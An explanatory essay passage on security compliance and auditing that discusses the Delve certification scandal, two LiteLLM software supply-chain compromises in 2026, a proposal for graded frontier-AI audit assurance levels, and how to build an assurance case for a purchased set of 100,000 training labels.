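Attackers compromised LiteLLM's software in March 2026. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM described itself as certified to SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed as of a single date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period of months. TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, according to TechInformed.

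The accusations against Delve came just before the attack. Channel Insider's *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps* dates them to 18 March, when an anonymous author called Deepdelver published the article *Delve*. Deepdelver (2026) alleges that the company produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions on behalf of "certification mills" that approved them without proper checks. The author's employer was a Delve customer. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the author says a few hundred clients received messages in December claiming their audit reports had leaked through a public spreadsheet. Delve's leadership denied a breach, and security staff at several client companies began to investigate.

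Delve replied on 20 March that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports. It said that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and that customers can use their own auditors. On 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, it offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that the start-up investor Y Combinator then asked Delve to leave its programme, citing a breakdown of trust. Hills describes the allegations as serious but still contested, and Y Combinator's decision does not prove them.

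Delve's reply describes how the work should be divided, but it doesn't settle the main question of who wrote the auditors' conclusions. If Delve drafted them and the auditors merely signed, the auditors' formal independence meant little. A buyer can ask the auditor directly who did the testing, what they tested and how long it took. Identical wording in reports on very different companies is a warning sign. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* adds that a record of zero incidents across dozens of organisations should make buyers curious, and suggests asking what has changed since the report.

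LiteLLM's customers would have learned little about the weaknesses behind the March attack even from honest certificates. An ISO 27001 certificate would have shown that the company had a process for managing security risks, and a SOC 2 report would have shown that an auditor had tested the controls within its scope. If that scope included the build system, the auditor might have questioned the long-lived publishing passwords, but would have been less likely to notice an unpinned security scanner in a build script. Neither document covers whether labels are correct, so a labelling vendor could hold both and still sell 100,000 labels made by clicking at random.

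### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM soon provided a better test. On 30 March, Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* announced that the company would seek both certifications again with Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced that the work was complete and validated by an independent auditor. Then, on 21 October, LiteLLM's release system published another malicious version.

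*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally put a configuration file containing a master key in a public code repository. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to get into an experimental platform for coding agents and found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, which gave access to all the company's code.

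The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's identity to start the release and the other's to approve it. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the restriction anyway.

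The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and 43 minutes, and the infected container images were available for nearly an hour longer. In March, requiring an attestation from LiteLLM's build system could have stopped the attack, but in October the company's own system built and signed the malicious version, so it would have passed the same check. Waiting three days before installing new releases would have protected users both times.

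The new SOC 2 report could have left out an experimental platform and still been accurate about the months and systems it covered. A report about a past period also could not have covered the company's decision to relax a rule that same week. The uncancelled key is harder to excuse, since cancelling exposed keys is an ordinary security control. An auditor who tested that incident should have found the failure, but auditors test samples, which may not have included it.

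### Grading independent audits

A more ambitious proposal is to state openly how much each audit can detect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels. The paper accompanied the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage that campaigns for independent audits of the leading AI developers (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The paper's cost figures are its own loose estimates.

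| Level | Duration and cost | Evidence about training | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Mostly the developer's own statements | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of the logs and some of the data | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
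| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All the data, with cryptographic records of training | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or with the hardware supply chain |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Level 3 relies on proofs of training, which nobody has demonstrated for a leading model.

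Under this scheme, an auditor would see no actual training data until level 2, and even then would see only part of it, which might not include the 100,000 comparisons. Auditing the whole company is also an expensive way to check one purchase. At two minutes per comparison and $30 an hour, the labelling would cost about $100,000, a third or less of the price of a level 1 audit.

The proposal's expiry rule is useful even for small purchases. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lose its status when one of them changes. If LiteLLM's report had depended on the device in the office approving every release, relaxing that requirement would have suspended the report. The suspension would have warned customers before the attack, as long as someone was monitoring the condition.

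They also go further than most schemes on independence. An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but that is not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract after a harsh report. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. That limit is hard to meet in a field with so few leading developers. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

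AVERI's own interests deserve the same scrutiny. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million from donors including the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. The paper's contributors include staff of the AI Underwriting Company, the model-testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, and the product-testing firm UL Solutions. They know the subject well, but some of their employers could gain work if audits became routine.

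### An assurance case for the 100,000 comparisons

The developer can make a much narrower claim about the labels it bought. For example, it might tell customers that at most 5 percent of the labels are wrong and that each can be traced to a verified annotator. It can support this claim with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each part of a claim to evidence.

The earlier review, which rejected 40 of 400 labels, contradicts this claim. Suppose the vendor therefore has other people redo the worst annotators' work and delivers version 2.0. An outside assessor draws 1,000 labels at random from the new file, and reviewers find 30 of them wrong.

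| Part of the claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| It concerns this file | The hash of version 2.0 matches the one the vendor signed | Any later version needs a new assessment |
| At most 5 percent of labels are wrong | 30 wrong in a random 1,000; reviewers also caught 45 of 50 planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| Every label has a recorded annotator | A script finds an annotator code and a time for all 100,000 labels | The vendor could have entered false records |
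| Every code belongs to a verified person | The assessor compares the vendor's identity records with all 100 people on video calls | Forged documents, or one person posing as several |
| That person made the labels | Login records, checks at random times and hidden gold items | Someone could pass the checks and hand over other work, or copy a chatbot |

The observed error rate of 3 percent leaves only a thin margin. Allowing for luck in the sample, the reviewers would probably reject at most about 4 percent of the whole order. If they catch 90 percent of wrong labels, the true error rate is then at most about 4.5 percent. However, a test with 50 planted errors cannot rule out a catch rate of 80 percent, which would raise that upper limit to just above 5 percent. If the assessor planted 200 errors and the reviewers caught 180, the limit would be about 4.7 percent even with a pessimistic estimate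 of their catch rate. These figures cautiously assume that the reviewers never reject a right label.

The word "each" is harder to verify. One borrowed account would make the claim false for 1,000 labels, so calling a sample of 20 annotators is not enough. Calling all 100 for 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, which is feasible, but a call cannot show who used the account on other days. The developer could more honestly claim that every label is tagged with the code of a person whose identity the assessor checked, and that the checks found no sign of account sharing.

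The claim also does not cover deliberate tampering, which can do serious harm while barely changing the error rate. The developer would need a separate claim about tampering, supported by comparisons between annotators on each subject.

Finally, the statement should commit the developer to withdrawing it if the file changes, if an annotator turns out to have taken bribes, or if the vendor cannot produce the records behind a label. New labelling instructions would make the old statement less useful, because they would change what counts as a wrong label, but they would not make it false.

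### Whether independent audits should be compulsory

The main argument for auditing is that outsiders cannot check a developer's claims from public information, and much of what they would need is legitimately confidential. An auditor can examine this confidential material and publish only the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

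Compulsory certification would prevent developers with something to hide from opting out, as they can under a voluntary system. It would also stop careless developers from undercutting careful ones by avoiding the cost. A labelling vendor that expects an audit also has a reason to keep raw labels and annotator codes from the start, which matters because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

One objection is that even a level 1 audit could cost enough to ruin a small developer. The AVERI proposal limits this problem by concentrating on frontier companies. Checking a single dataset is also much cheaper, since reviewing 1,000 comparisons at five minutes each takes about 83 hours.

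Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an auditor that works for several rivals would hold secrets from all of them, as Mercor did. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or through systems that let them run tests without copying the data. Brundage and colleagues mention one such system, which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried only on small models outside commercial use.

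Weak standards are probably the best reason to hesitate to require certificates. If a law required dataset certificates before prEN 18284 was ready, assessors would tend to check whether the documents exist, because that is easiest. Demand for quick, cheap certificates would also grow, and if the accusations against Delve are true, a market for them already exists. Buyers who stopped asking their own questions could end up worse off than if there were no certificates.

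Audits at the lower levels also cannot reliably detect deliberate deception. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. A dishonest vendor could give its best annotators the batches it expects an auditor to examine. The auditor can prevent this trick by drawing the sample from the whole order, and only after delivery.

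A narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. The law could require developers of high-risk systems to keep the raw labels, instructions and annotator records, and to let an assessor they did not choose arrange for a random sample to be relabelled. Regulators could introduce this before they agree on a full standard for data quality, because the developer's own instructions already define what counts as a wrong label. Current EU rules do not go that far. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most standalone high-risk systems assess their own conformity, so the December 2027 deadline will not by itself require an outside assessor to check their labelling records.
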